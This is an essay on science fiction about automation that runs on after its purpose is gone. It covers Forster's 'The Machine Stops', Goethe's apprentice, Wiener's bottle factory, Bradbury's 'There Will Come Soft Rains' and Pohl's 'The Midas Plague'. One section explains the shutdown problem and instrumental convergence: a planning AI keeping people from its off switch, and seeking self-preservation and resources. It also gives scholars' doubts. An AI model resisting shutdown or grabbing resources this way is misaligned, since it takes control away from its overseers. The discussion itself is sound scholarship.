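# Fiction of automated production that runs on after its purpose has gone

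## Machines that cannot tell when to stop

Science fiction has long included stories about automated production that outlives its purpose. A machine or network of machines keeps working after the people who wanted the work have died, moved on or had enough, and the harm comes from the work itself. *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is an early example. Its characters live underground, each alone in a room, and few of them travel because every place on earth has come to look the same. The airships still fly because keeping the service running is easier than stopping it. Ship after ship rises from the shafts at Rye or Christchurch, crosses a crowded sky and docks in the south with nobody on board.

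Forster accounts for the empty airships in that passage without a villain. Any story of this kind raises the questions of what the machine is meant to do, what would make it stop and why nobody stops it. The airships follow a timetable that doesn't depend on passengers, so they keep flying when there are none. People could in principle cancel the flights, but no one has enough reason to take the trouble.

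A garden sprinkler can illustrate the first few terms. Suppose a household wants a green lawn and buys a sprinkler that runs until a sensor in the soil reads "wet". That reading is a *proxy objective*, a measurable target given to a machine in place of what people want from it. Wet soil and green grass usually go together, but if the sensor sits under the eaves, where the spray never reaches, it stays dry and the sprinkler floods the lawn. The wet reading is also the sprinkler's *stop condition*, the state in which its builders meant it to stop. (A target such as "as much as possible" has no stop condition.) If the sprinkler draws on the household's drinking well, that is *resource capture*, because the machine does its task by taking something that people need. If new owners pave over the lawn and leave the sprinkler running, it has a *lapsed purpose*, meaning that the need behind the task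 no longer exists, which a soil sensor cannot detect.

### The apprentice, the Machine and the bottle factory

The pattern is older than science fiction. In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), which Frazin (2021) dates to 1797, a sorcerer's pupil tries out a spell while his master is away. He orders an old broom to stand on two legs and carry water from the river for a bath. The broom works quickly and well, but when the tub and every basin are full, the boy tells it to stand still and finds that he has forgotten the word that would turn it back into a broom. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves get up and fetch water. The master comes home and sends the brooms into the corner with a few words.

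In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the boy does want the water that the broom fetches, but his order doesn't include stopping when the bath is full. The broom stops only when it is given a magic word, so stopping it depends on one person remembering that word. Many later stories have a similar machine but no master to stop it.

Forster's Machine has no master either, although it has a Central Committee. It feeds, houses and connects all of humanity. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automation* entry describes the story as a response to H. G. Wells's optimistic writing about the future. The people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, so the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. When the music develops a fault, the heroine complains to the Committee of the Mending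 Apparatus. It promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, which does not receive personal complaints, and the Mending Apparatus itself later needs repair.

That apparatus is also the story's nearest thing to a monster. The heroine's son, Kuno, climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft and survives on the air that escapes after him. The apparatus repairs the hole, cutting off his air, then sends up long white tubes like worms that clear the hollow of everything movable, including brushwood, bundles of fern and Kuno himself. "The Machine proceeds — but not to our goal," he tells his mother. The authorities destroy strong infants and threaten Kuno with exposure on the surface, but the catastrophe does not depend on their cruelty. It comes when the Machine breaks down and people die because they can no longer live without it, so they could not safely use an off switch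 even if someone found one.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the apprentice's story to engineering. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues that people cannot assume they will always be able to interfere with a machine they have made. Machines work faster than people do, and people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has done it. Control also requires knowing what the machine is doing, as well as having the power to intervene. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because his body does not tell him what position he is in. People may not know "until too late, when to turn it off", just as the apprentice might have drowned before he found the charm if he had had to look it up in his master's library.

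The essay's own example is closer to the fiction of the 1950s. Someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Productivity is a proxy for the owner's real objective, which is to sell bottles. Nothing prevents him from closing the factory, and the switch presumably works, but he doesn't know in time that he should use it. Wiener applies the same reasoning to a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country is destroyed. Wiener concludes that where people cannot interfere once the action has begun, they had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

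### Machines with a reason to stay on

The broom and the bottle factory do nothing to protect themselves. Later theorists asked what happens when a machine can plan. Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring home milk. If someone switches it off on its way to the shop, it will fail, so a robot that plans well has a reason to keep people away from the switch. The *shutdown problem* is the problem of building a goal-directed system that lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports a leading formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which requires a system that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, the problem would be trivial, since a machine that does nothing is easy to switch off.

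Simple arithmetic shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose people will press the button with probability *g* if the robot leaves it alone, and with a smaller probability *f* if the robot interferes. Judged by the robot's own goal, let *U* be the value of carrying on and *P* the value of being off. Interference improves the expected outcome by (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*), which is positive whenever the robot can achieve more switched on than off. Thornley derives a more general result from six assumptions about the system's preferences and planning. One is that the system ranks only outcomes and is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself. Some proposed remedies work by making this assumption false.

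*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers the reverse design, in which a system's primary goal is to shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work for as long as it fails to do so. The system would work until it became capable enough to switch itself off. This goal would still need careful wording, because a system could also shut itself down by blowing up the world.

The *orthogonality thesis* is an answer to readers of these stories who object that a machine clever enough to run an economy would see that its work had lost its point. The thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A route planner, for example, can use the same skill to look for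 the shortest road or the longest. Bostrom's own examples are minds that count the grains of sand on Boracay or make as many paperclips as possible. Such a mind could know that nobody wants the paperclips, but that knowledge would give it no reason to stop. The thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that anyone is likely to build such a mind.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom remarks that most people file a tax return whatever their other goals, because doing so avoids trouble that would get in the way. For an artificial agent, the common means would include its own continued operation, even if it does not value survival for its own sake. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, lists resource acquisition alongside self-preservation. If the claim holds, a planning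 machine could resist shutdown and deprive people of land or energy without any hostility toward them.

Researchers disagree about how much the claim predicts. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, and that staying on may serve one but damage another, such as respect for what people prefer. Its behavior therefore can't be predicted without specifying its goals and their weights. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that none of the leading defenses establishes a version of the claim strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a little more favorable. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that it will predict much in general, though he thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance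 of near-absolute power. Fiction tends to choose the case where these doubts apply least, a machine with a single goal and the freedom to act anywhere on the planet. The plots are coherent as a result, but they don't show whether real systems will have such narrow goals or such a strong position.

### America around 1950

Much of the best-known fiction of runaway production comes from the United States in the decade after the Second World War, when newspapers as well as science fiction magazines were writing about the automatic factory. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces part of the interest to wartime work on a new antiaircraft cannon, from which Wiener and his colleagues developed cybernetics, the science of systems that steer by feedback. Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948 and a popular version, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in 1950. In a 1949 piece, which John Markoff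 quotes in a New York Times article reposted by Beyond THC, he warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines while still valuing people as they already did. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he expected demand for purely repetitive factory labor to end abruptly and permanently. According to an old press report on the website Afflictor, he thought the robot factory would take 10 or 20 years to become established, and less if there was a war with Russia.

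A factory that runs itself might also build other factories. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the logic of this by 1948. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), he imagines a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of machine part float in large numbers, and asks whether a machine made of these parts could assemble another like itself. His design has a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives; a copier, which duplicates descriptions; a controller; and a description of the other three components. The controller has the constructor build what the description specifies, has the copier duplicate the description, inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the completed machine. The result is a *self-replicating machine*, one that builds working copies of itself from materials around it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of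 such machines in the mid-20th century, explains how the design avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions: the constructor uses the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

Von Neumann's system can also make a product. If the description includes another machine, *F*, the system builds *F* along with each copy of itself. A chance error in the description of *F* changes the product but does not harm the copying. The cycle continues whether or not anyone has a use for the product, and the scheme has no stop condition except, by implication, running out of parts in the reservoir. It was far from a practical plan. *From Idea to Reality* notes that it made no provision for fuel, energy or self-repair, and that von Neumann's one detailed version, a pattern on a grid of squares, needed about 200,000 squares for a single machine and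 its description. Popular science magazines were nevertheless writing about the scheme by the mid-1950s.

American households were also buying cars, refrigerators and television sets on a scale that had been impossible during the war, and manufacturers depended on them to keep buying. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Americans had to reckon with a war that could empty their own cities. Writers of the early 1950s could therefore draw on factories without workers, a public under pressure to consume, and a way for people to vanish overnight while some of their machinery kept running. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the imagery of automation grew grimmer in this decade, from Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) to the self-running factories of Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955). But several writers around the magazine editor John W. Campbell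 argued in their stories that robots and computers would be a great asset if people learned to use them responsibly.

One claim about fiction and AI is that writers favor villains, machines that hate or rebel or want to rule, and seldom show a machine that does its damage mindlessly. Bostrom gives a reason to expect this, which is that people readily credit machines with human drives. As an illustration, he uses a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would be attracted to the same women as the artist. A novelist who imagines machines this way will think of ambition or revenge before a machine that makes too many bottles. This explanation does not show that the claim is true. Villains could be common without mindless failure being rare, as the length of the Encyclopedia's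 entry on automation suggests, so the two halves of the claim need separate tests. The stories also need to be sorted with care, because a character may see malice in a machine that is only following orders. Goethe's apprentice calls the broom a creature from hell and sees spite in its face, although it is bringing him the water he asked for.

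## The house that serves a dead family: Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains"

The American writer Ray Bradbury's story *There Will Come Soft Rains*, published in May 1950, has no living people in it. It follows an automatic house in Allendale, California, through August 4, 2026, the last day the house operates. A nuclear explosion has flattened the city and killed the family who lived there, but the house still stands and keeps to their timetable.

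### The last day

At seven, a clock in the living room sings that it is time to get up. Nine minutes later, the kitchen stove makes eight slices of toast, eight fried eggs, sixteen slices of bacon, two coffees and two glasses of milk. A voice from the ceiling gives the date and the name of the city, and says the insurance and the gas bill are due. At 8:01, the clock announces that it is time to leave for school and work. The garage door lifts, stays open a long time and comes down. At half past eight, a metal wedge scrapes the cold breakfast into the sink, and at 9:15 robot mice run out of the walls to vacuum the rugs.

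Bradbury holds back the explanation until ten o'clock, when the sun comes out over a city of rubble. The lawn sprinklers start at a quarter past and wet the west wall of the house, which the bomb's flash burned black except for five patches of paint. Four patches are the outlines of a man mowing the lawn, a woman bending to pick flowers, and a boy and girl with their hands in the air. The fifth is the outline of the ball the children were throwing.

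At noon, the family's dog whines on the porch, starving and covered with sores. The front door recognizes its voice and opens, and the mice follow it through the house, cleaning up the mud. The dog yelps at every door upstairs, then scratches at the kitchen door. The stove is making pancakes inside, but the dog never gets in. It runs in circles, dies, and lies in the parlor for an hour before the mice detect decay. By 2:15 the dog is gone, and sparks fly up the chimney from the cellar incinerator. Twenty minutes later, bridge tables unfold on the patio, with martinis and egg-salad sandwiches.

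The afternoon and evening pass in the same way. The nursery walls show a film of lions and giraffes, the bath fills at five, and a lit cigar appears in the study. At 9:05, a voice asks Mrs. McClellan which poem she would like. When nobody answers, it picks one by her favorite poet, Sara Teasdale. In this 1918 war poem, which gives the story its title, the birds and the spring would hardly notice if humanity died out.

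At ten, the wind throws a branch through the kitchen window, and a bottle of cleaning solvent breaks over the stove. Alarm voices shout, doors spring shut, and pumps spray water from the ceilings until the reserve supply runs out. Nozzles in the attic then drive the fire back with green foam, but the flames climb the outside of the house and blow up the "attic brain" that directs the pumps. By dawn, only one wall is standing, and a voice inside it repeats the new date, August 5, 2026.

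### Timers and sensors

Most of the house runs on a clock. The stove, sprinklers, card tables and bath start at set times, and several also stop at set times. The tables, for example, fold away at four. But the schedule as a whole repeats every day, with no condition for ending it, and nothing in it depends on whether anyone has eaten, bathed or played cards.

The house has sensors, but they mostly detect things that are present. The door responds to the dog's voice, the mice to dirt, a window shade to a sparrow brushing the glass, and the pumps to fire. Hardly anything responds to a person's absence, and where the house does register silence, its builders have supplied a routine for it. When foxes and cats outside fail to give the password, the house shuts its windows. When Mrs. McClellan fails to name a poem, the voice in the study takes her silence to mean she has no preference. Neither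 routine treats silence as a sign that the family has gone.

The other half of the mechanism is self-protection, which Bradbury describes as bordering on "a mechanical paranoia". This resembles the theorists' claim that a planning machine will try to keep itself running, but the house does not plan or work out that it must survive to make breakfast. It has locks, shades and fire pumps because homeowners want them. The Encyclopedia.com essay *There Will Come Soft Rains* calls the house's apparent survival instinct only an imitation of human behavior. No one tries to switch the house off, so the story leaves open whether it would resist.

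Service and fire protection do interfere with each other once. The pumps fail because the reserve water "had filled baths and washed dishes for many quiet days", even though nobody was there to take the baths. A device that cancelled the five o'clock bath would have left more water for the fire, but the story gives no reason to think it would have been enough.

The house is a modest machine compared with Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner. It makes the same breakfast every day and doesn't look for ways to make more. It stays on its own plot of land and takes nothing that a living person needs. The bomb killed the family, and the house's worst failure toward a living creature is that it cooks pancakes a few feet from a starving dog without feeding it. Food might not have saved the dog. Encyclopedia.com attributes its death to radiation, and literary scholar Oliver Tearle's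 *A Summary and Analysis of Ray Bradbury's 'There Will Come Soft Rains'* attributes at least its wasted body and sores to the same cause. The story is therefore an almost pure case of lapsed purpose, with very little of the resource capture or runaway output found in other stories about automatic production.

One exception comes in the last seconds before the roof falls. The stove is making breakfasts "at a psychopathic rate", with ten dozen eggs and twenty dozen strips of bacon, and each time the fire burns the food, the stove starts again. Bradbury may only want to show a machine going mad. But if the stove cooks more whenever the food disappears, then it uses a cleared plate as a proxy for a fed family, and fire clears plates faster than people do. For that moment the house has a measurable target and unlimited demand for its product, and it immediately overproduces.

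Bradbury's narrator, like Goethe's apprentice, attributes feelings to the machinery. The mice are "angry" at having to pick up mud, and the incinerator sits in its corner like "evil Baal", the false god of the Old Testament. Tearle takes the comparison to mean that all technology is an idol which people worship at their peril. But Bradbury also calls the house an altar with ten thousand attendants, where "the gods had gone away" and the ritual continued without them. Here the family are the gods and the machines are the worshippers, which fits the plot better because the devices go on serving when nobody is left to serve.

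### Should the house have noticed?

The designer Chris Noessel, who reviews the technology in science fiction, thinks the house is a bad product. In *Design Notes for Ray Bradbury's Ghost*, Noessel (2019) points out that it can identify a dog by its voice and understand a spoken request for a poem, so it should be able to detect that its occupants have gone silent. He would also expect such a house to detect that the bathwater is unused, that no one is opening doors, and that the plates weigh as much after a meal as before it. Together, these signs suggest that nobody is home. Nuclear war may be an unusual case for a designer to plan for, but the house should at least be able to cope with a family going on holiday.

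The longer the family has been dead, the more evidence the house has had that they are gone. NPR's *Today is the day after Ray Bradbury's post-apocalyptic world* (2026) sets the story on the day after the war. The Russian tabloid KP.RU, in *Страшное пророчество Рэя Брэдбери* ("Ray Bradbury's terrible prophecy"), also puts the explosion around the night before, partly because batteries might run the robots for a day. If so, only one breakfast has gone uneaten, which could mean that everyone overslept. But the line about the water supply mentions many quiet days, and Haisty (2022), in *There Will Come Soft Rains by Ray Bradbury*, also has the house running on for days. The text supports the longer reading, which makes Noessel's complaint stronger.

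The story's 1950 date is only a weak defense, even though a machine then meant relays and tape. Bradbury invented the house's voice recognition, and weighing a plate was well within the technology of the time.

A better answer is that the house has no single mind that could draw the inference. A weather box on the front door sings about the rain at eight o'clock, yet the sprinklers come on at 10:15, a quarter of an hour after the sun comes out. One part of the house has registered the rain, but the information never reaches the sprinklers. Bradbury tells us only that the attic brain directs the pumps, and when it explodes in the fire, the other devices carry on. The mower cuts the grass, an umbrella goes in and out of the front door, and a voice reads poetry in the burning study. On this reading, the door can recognize the dog while the stove has no record of it, much as each specialist in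 Forster's Machine masters one part of the whole. This explains the failure without excusing it, since Noessel could reply that a good designer would have connected the parts.

One phrase in the story complicates Noessel's claim that the house still thinks there are people in it. When the dog has tried every door upstairs, it understands, "as the house realized", that only silence is there. If the phrase is more than a figure of speech, the house already has the information that Noessel wants it to detect, yet it still unfolds the bridge tables that afternoon. It would then lack a rule for changing its timetable when no one is there, and a sensor alone would not stop it from making breakfast.

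Noessel's redesign of the house shows how far better sensing would help. His house would check its sensors for signs that the people had returned, compost spoiled ingredients and order replacements. It would notice that the dog was ill, try to call the vet and override its owners' preferences to make the dog some pancakes. The dog would start the fire by snatching at the food on the stove, and the house would call a fire department that no longer exists. As it burned, it would keep giving advice on how to escape, in case its sensors had missed someone.

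The redesigned house wastes less and treats the dog better, but it still works for the dead. Its sensors can detect that nobody is home but not that nobody will ever return, because the house is just as empty when its owners are on holiday as when they have been killed. It is right to wait for a family on holiday, so it will also wait for this one until something breaks. Noessel accepts this, since he wants to keep the sadness of a well-designed system that serves absent masters. His objection holds against cooking bacon that nobody eats, but his redesign still leaves the house working after its purpose has gone. To stop for good, the house would need news from outside or a decision in advance about how long to wait.

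### Versions and dates

Two versions of the story appeared within days of each other in May 1950. *Collier's* magazine printed a one-page text in its May 6 issue, and a revised version became a chapter of *The Martian Chronicles*, Bradbury's book of linked stories about the settlement of Mars. The magazine text takes place on April 28, 1985. In *2 versions of There Will Come Soft Rains?*, a thread on a Bradbury message board, a teacher asks why the class's copy opens with "The house was a good house" and ends in 1985 when the copy on the internet ends in 2026. KP.RU, a tabloid that obtained photographs of the magazine, reports that the earlier version also has the house built in 1980 and mentions nine thousand explosions. The tabloid makes errors elsewhere, such as dating Bradbury's death to 2021 instead of 2012, but its date for the story matches the teacher's copy.

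The 1997 edition of *The Martian Chronicles* moved every date forward by 31 years, so the house now burns in 2057. The Brazilian magazine Veja, in *Visionário, Ray Bradbury narra em conto o fim do mundo* ("Visionary, Ray Bradbury tells of the end of the world in a short story"), attributes the change to a wish not to frighten readers with an imminent apocalypse. A reader on the message board guesses that the date was moved to keep the story possible. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from Bradbury.

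Bradbury explained where the story came from when he introduced it for Josh Pachter's *Top Science Fiction*. Pachter recalls on his page for the book that in early 1983 he wrote to more than a hundred science fiction authors, inviting each to choose and introduce their best, favorite or most representative story. Bradbury chose this one, and his introduction traces it to a photograph of a wall in Hiroshima that preserved the shadows of people killed by the bomb. The five patches of paint were therefore the starting point, and the automatic house gave him a way to show what the family's absence was like. This may be why he gave the engineering so little attention. His biographer Jonathan Eller, interviewed in Library of America's *Jonathan R. Eller on Ray Bradbury*, says Bradbury had little technical knowledge and mistrusted the people in control of machines more than the machines themselves.

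The NBC radio series *Dimension X* broadcast an adaptation on June 17, 1950, six weeks after *Collier's* published the story, and its narrator opens with almost the same words as the magazine text. The best-known film version is a 1984 animated short by the Soviet studio Uzbekfilm. Rambler's *Дату конца света нашли в романе Рэя Брэдбери* (2026) ("The date of the end of the world found in a Ray Bradbury novel") names its director as Nazim Tulyakhodzhaev and says that many still count it among the strongest screen images of life after the apocalypse.

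According to KP.RU's description, the film takes place on December 31, 2026, and the robots come to wake a family who are now ash in their beds. Bradbury puts the remains on an outside wall, where only the sprinklers reach them. The film puts them where the robots work, so it is much harder to blame the robots' failure to notice on missing information. The film also shows a window with green fields and a breeze in the curtains. The window is actually a screen, which goes dark and slides away to reveal a nuclear winter. The house has been producing a pleasant view as well as breakfast, and a survivor who relied on that view would have known less about the world than someone with an ordinary window.

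### When the date arrived

As August 2026 approached, some news outlets treated the story as a prophecy for that month. Rambler asked whether readers should expect the end of the world the following week, then explained that the war in the story happens earlier and that Bradbury had predicted nothing for August 5. KP.RU considered a theory, which it called almost conspiratorial, that the year 2026 is a code because it falls 81 years after 1945, and 81 is the square of nine, matching the August 9 date of the Nagasaki bombing. The story's earlier setting of April 1985 doesn't fit the code, and the tabloid itself concluded that the exact date was not a prophecy.

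On August 5, NPR's presenters reported that humans were still here and that smart speakers and thermostats were not yet their only legacy. The broadcast included a clip of Bradbury from 2004: "I warn. I make warnings, but I don't predict a cataclysm." Eller similarly says in the Library of America interview that Bradbury saw himself as a preventer of certain futures. A warning doesn't fail if the disaster doesn't happen, so the fact that August 4 passed quietly counts neither for nor against the story.

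Much of the coverage looked instead at how well Bradbury had foreseen the modern home. Rambler wrote that his most frightening prediction had already come true with voice assistants and robot cleaners. *There Will Come Soft Rains* (2026), an essay posted on the forum site GreaterWrong on the day the story is set, asks why Bradbury made the house show off its competence by reminding its owners what year it is and which city they live in. In the story, these reminders show readers that the house is accurate about everything except the one fact that matters, which is that the family is dead. Pleasanton Weekly's *Reflecting on our world on Ray Bradbury's famous date* (2026), a guest column in a Californian local paper, asks whether progress means anything if people leave the best parts of themselves behind.

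Fewer writers paid attention to the routine that continues for nobody. Veja warned that without diplomacy and humanism, intelligent machines will be empty mechanisms repeating routines for no one. KP.RU went further and asked what powerful AI and digital copies of people would do if something happened to the originals. It suggested that they might go on talking to one another under human names, fly into space and go to work. Bradbury's house couldn't have kept going for long. A branch through a window is enough to end its service, it can't refill its water supply once the reserve has gone, and nothing in the story shows it repairing itself or building another house.

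## Robots that make too much: Pohl's "The Midas Plague"

In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague", robots produce far more than anyone wants, and the government makes citizens use it up. Unlike the dead people for whom Bradbury's house makes the same breakfast every day, these citizens are alive, but they can't consume the goods fast enough. *Galaxy Science Fiction* printed the story in April 1954. The writer Lester del Rey later chose it for *The Best of Frederik Pohl* (Pohl, 1975), in which Pohl explains in an afterword how he came to write it.

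### How the economy works

In Pohl's future, atomic power is unlimited and robots do most of the mining, farming and building. They have cleared jungles and swamps to make room for offices and factories, and the factories make enough goods for a dozen worlds. Pohl compares production to a pipeline in which whatever goes in at one end has to come out at the other, so somebody has to consume the goods.

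The National Ration Board enforces this by setting each household a quota of points in categories such as food, textiles and entertainment. Robot cashiers stamp the household's ration book, and the household hands it in every month to prove that it has consumed its share. The household also returns its used belongings, and inspectors check that they are worn out. EBSCO explains that the stamps require people to consume, unlike ordinary ration stamps, which permit them to buy. A household that falls short gets a bigger quota, so families who are behind tend to fall further behind. When Morey Fry, the hero, returns some bathing trunks and beach umbrellas that he has barely used, the Board adds 435 points to his quota for the month.

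The lower a person's class, the more he has to consume. Morey is poor, so he has 26 rooms, five cars and nine robots, and works only one day a week. He spends four of the other six days consuming. His wife, Cherry, comes from a wealthy family and grew up in a five-room cottage, where she hoed the garden and played cards for matchsticks. Her father, a judge, works five days a week and considers work the greatest luxury. Her parents' generous wedding present is to accept a car, a birdbath and a set of living-room furniture from the couple.

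This system makes people ill, though nobody in it wants to hurt anyone. Cherry eats until she puts on weight, then bursts into tears and says she is tired of being poor. Morey attends group therapy with eleven therapists and no other patients. One therapist admits that they can't risk curing people too well, because a man without inhibitions might burn down his house or throw his food in the river.

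The blog entry *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016) quotes the critic M. J. Ryder, who argues that Pohl used his experience as an advertising copywriter to show people behaving like machines. Consumption becomes mechanical, and only the very rich are free not to consume. Morey has to work hard at consuming, unlike the consumers aboard the Axiom, the spaceship in the film *WALL-E*. He lathers himself three times in the shower and uses every lotion on the shelf.

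His paid job adds to the glut. He designs game machines for the Bradmoor Amusements Company, and his masterpiece takes bets in ration stamps, which are proof of past consumption. Players get back an average of eight points for every ten they risk, so they have to consume more to make up the loss. With each round, the machine also gives them a piece of gum, which they use up before the next round.

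### Morey's solution

After a quarrel with Cherry, Morey gets drunk in a bar with Walter and Tanaquil Bigelow, who belong to an anti-robot group. Walter compares the robots to a folk tale's magic mill, which gives a boy the salt he needs and then keeps grinding. Tanaquil tells Morey that too many robots make too much of everything. He goes home and gives his robots an order, which he has forgotten by morning.

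Weeks later, he goes down to the robots' quarters and finds the butler in his golfing shoes, hitting a ball against a wall until the ball is ragged and the clubs are bent. The maids walk up and down in Cherry's best clothes, and the cooks prepare enormous meals. His companion robot, Henry, explains that they are doing just what he told them.

By then, the Board has promoted Morey for his record of consumption. Its inspectors accept everything the robots have worn out, and a news service interviews him for a feature on distinguished consumers. He panics only when the Bigelows propose to spread his method as a revolution, and he goes to the Board to confess. The Board already knows, because every robot is in constant radio contact with a central computer, Master Control, which has passed on the details. An official laughs at the idea of a penalty and tells him he is a hero. The Board has already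 adopted a tentative national program based on his scheme.

In Washington, Morey watches robots wear out a shipment of shoes. The officials are proud of this "closed cycle", which recovers the materials for new products and loses only a little power and labor. Morey is uneasy because he still sees it as waste. At a hat factory, he demonstrates the "satisfaction circuits" he had given his own robots to make them want the goods. When he adjusts the circuits, the factory's robots squabble over the hats, wear them proudly and work harder to produce more. After another adjustment, they want gloves. The Board can now create demand for whatever is piling up, and it dissolves itself before Morey gets home.

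The Board has met its target by giving up the purpose behind it. People make clothes so that someone will have something to wear. The Board measures how worn the clothes are, which is a reasonable proxy as long as only people wear them. Morey's robots wear out clothes that no person is using. Norbert Wiener's bottle manufacturer also relied on a proxy that stopped serving its purpose, but he found out too late, whereas the Ration Board sees exactly what has happened and makes it national policy.

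The Board's decision frees people from a miserable duty, and if the robots really enjoy their hats, then the hats do benefit someone. Pohl writes that the robots' pleasure shows in how they wear them, though he also calls their passion mechanical. But the Board adjusts the robots' wants to match goods the factories have already made, so those wants can't be the reason for making the goods. One engineer is delighted because the circuits remove every moral, legal and psychological objection. The circuits seem to be useful to the Board mainly because they let it destroy goods without calling it waste.

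In the closing scene, Morey and Cherry receive robot duplicates of themselves to do their consuming. Beside them is a third robot, less than two feet tall, to help with their unborn baby's quota. This is how Morey learns that Cherry is pregnant.

### Why nobody cuts production

An example with invented numbers shows why quotas can't solve the problem for long. Suppose the factories make 100 units of goods a year for each person, which is all a person can use, and using them takes two hours a day. Output then doubles every ten years (about 7 percent growth a year), while the amount a person can use stays the same.

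| Year | Output per person | Useful to a person | Surplus | Hours a day to use it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 20 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 8 |
| 30 | 800 | 100 | 700 | 16 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,500 | 32 |

By year 40, there aren't enough hours in the day to consume everything the robots make. Exempting the rich means everyone else has to consume more. If half the population consumes only 100 units each in year 20, the other half has to consume 700 each, which takes 14 hours a day.

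Morey's robots postpone the limit because they can consume around the clock. At a person's pace, each would use 1,200 units a year, so one robot per person would clear the surplus until about year 37. By year 70, each person would need eleven robots. Satisfied robots work harder and produce more, so the satisfaction circuits would make these dates come sooner. If the factories held output at 100 units, there would be no surplus in any year.

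The characters do consider cutting production. Tanaquil Bigelow says that people would starve without the robots and that slowing production down is only a slower way to die. The narrator compares plenty to a drug that an addict can quit outright, at the risk of fatal convulsions, but can't cut back gradually. These are reasons not to scrap the robots, but neither explains why a factory couldn't make fewer hats.

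Other details suggest that production could be reduced. At Bradmoor, a production run begins when Morey pushes a button. Master Control directs every robot in the country, so it could presumably tell them to do less. The Board must know the size of the glove surplus to adjust the robots' desire for gloves, and it could use the same figure to make fewer gloves. The Board has the information that Bradbury's house and Wiener's manufacturer lacked, and a way to act on it.

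The fault therefore lies mainly with the institutions. The Board distributes whatever the factories produce, Bradmoor invents new ways to use it up, and the therapists keep their patients from rebelling. Each does its job well, but none is responsible for deciding how much to make. This is a *diffuse failure*, harm that arises from many systems or institutions doing their ordinary work, with no one intending it. In a later story, Pohl wrote about factories that people really can't stop.

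### Can there be too much of everything?

Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, suggested the idea to Pohl, who at first turned it down. Pohl recalls telling Gold that he didn't believe for one second that a world with this problem could exist. He thinks Gold must have offered the premise to all the magazine's regular writers and that they refused too. Gold kept asking for a year or so, until Pohl noticed that he himself had begun working out the complications. The story became one of Pohl's most widely reprinted and appeared in economics textbooks. Pohl once listened to the economist Robert Theobald describe a possible future economy for 20 minutes before realizing that it was the plot of "The Midas Plague".

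Many economists would have shared Pohl's first reaction. Stoddard notes in *Economics in Science Fiction* that they had considered the fear of general overproduction a fallacy since Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist of the early 19th century. Say argued that people produce things to get other things. A baker who sells bread to buy shoes, for example, adds to the demand for shoes. An economy can make too much bread and too few shoes, but not too much of everything, because every product adds to the demand for others.

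John Maynard Keynes revived the fear during the Great Depression. He replied that the baker may sell his bread and keep the money. If enough people do this at once, the shoemaker can't sell his shoes, loses his income and stops buying bread. Each man may still want what the other makes, but people are spending too little, and the government can help by stimulating demand. Stoddard, who writes for a libertarian society, thinks such theories overlook that businesses invest savings in buildings, equipment and labor.

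Stoddard finds the same fear of overproduction in other fiction. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the authorities judge a new sport by how much equipment it needs. In Robert Heinlein's *Beyond This Horizon*, the government issues enough new money for people to buy everything the economy produces.

Pohl's glut is different from the one that Say and Keynes disagreed about. Extra spending power would help Keynes's unemployed shoemaker, who wants bread and can't afford it, but not Morey, who has all the bread he could want and would like the Board to stop giving him more. Pohl's factories also have hardly any human workers to lay off, so the story doesn't fit Stoddard's description of its danger as a depression, in which unsold goods lead to layoffs and layoffs lead to fewer sales.

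Say's argument doesn't quite fit either, because it assumes that producers want something in return. A baker who had enough of everything would take the afternoon off, but a robot keeps baking because it never worked in exchange for goods. Morey's circuits change this, since his hat-making robots now work for hats and gloves. The narrator says that the laws of supply and demand no longer apply just as the robots begin to behave like the producers in Say's theory.

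This doesn't explain why the factories' owners would pay to make things nobody wants. *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) points out that in a market, Pohl's glut would lead to bankruptcies, idle plants and falling prices until supply and demand balanced again. This is a good objection to the idea that automation alone could cause such a glut, but a weaker one to the story, where the Board prevents the correction by guaranteeing that someone will take the goods. The "rent seeking" in the post's title is the economists' term for making money by manipulating the rules instead of producing something of value. It describes Bradmoor better than the Board, whose officials are delighted to put themselves out of work.

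### Two uses of King Midas

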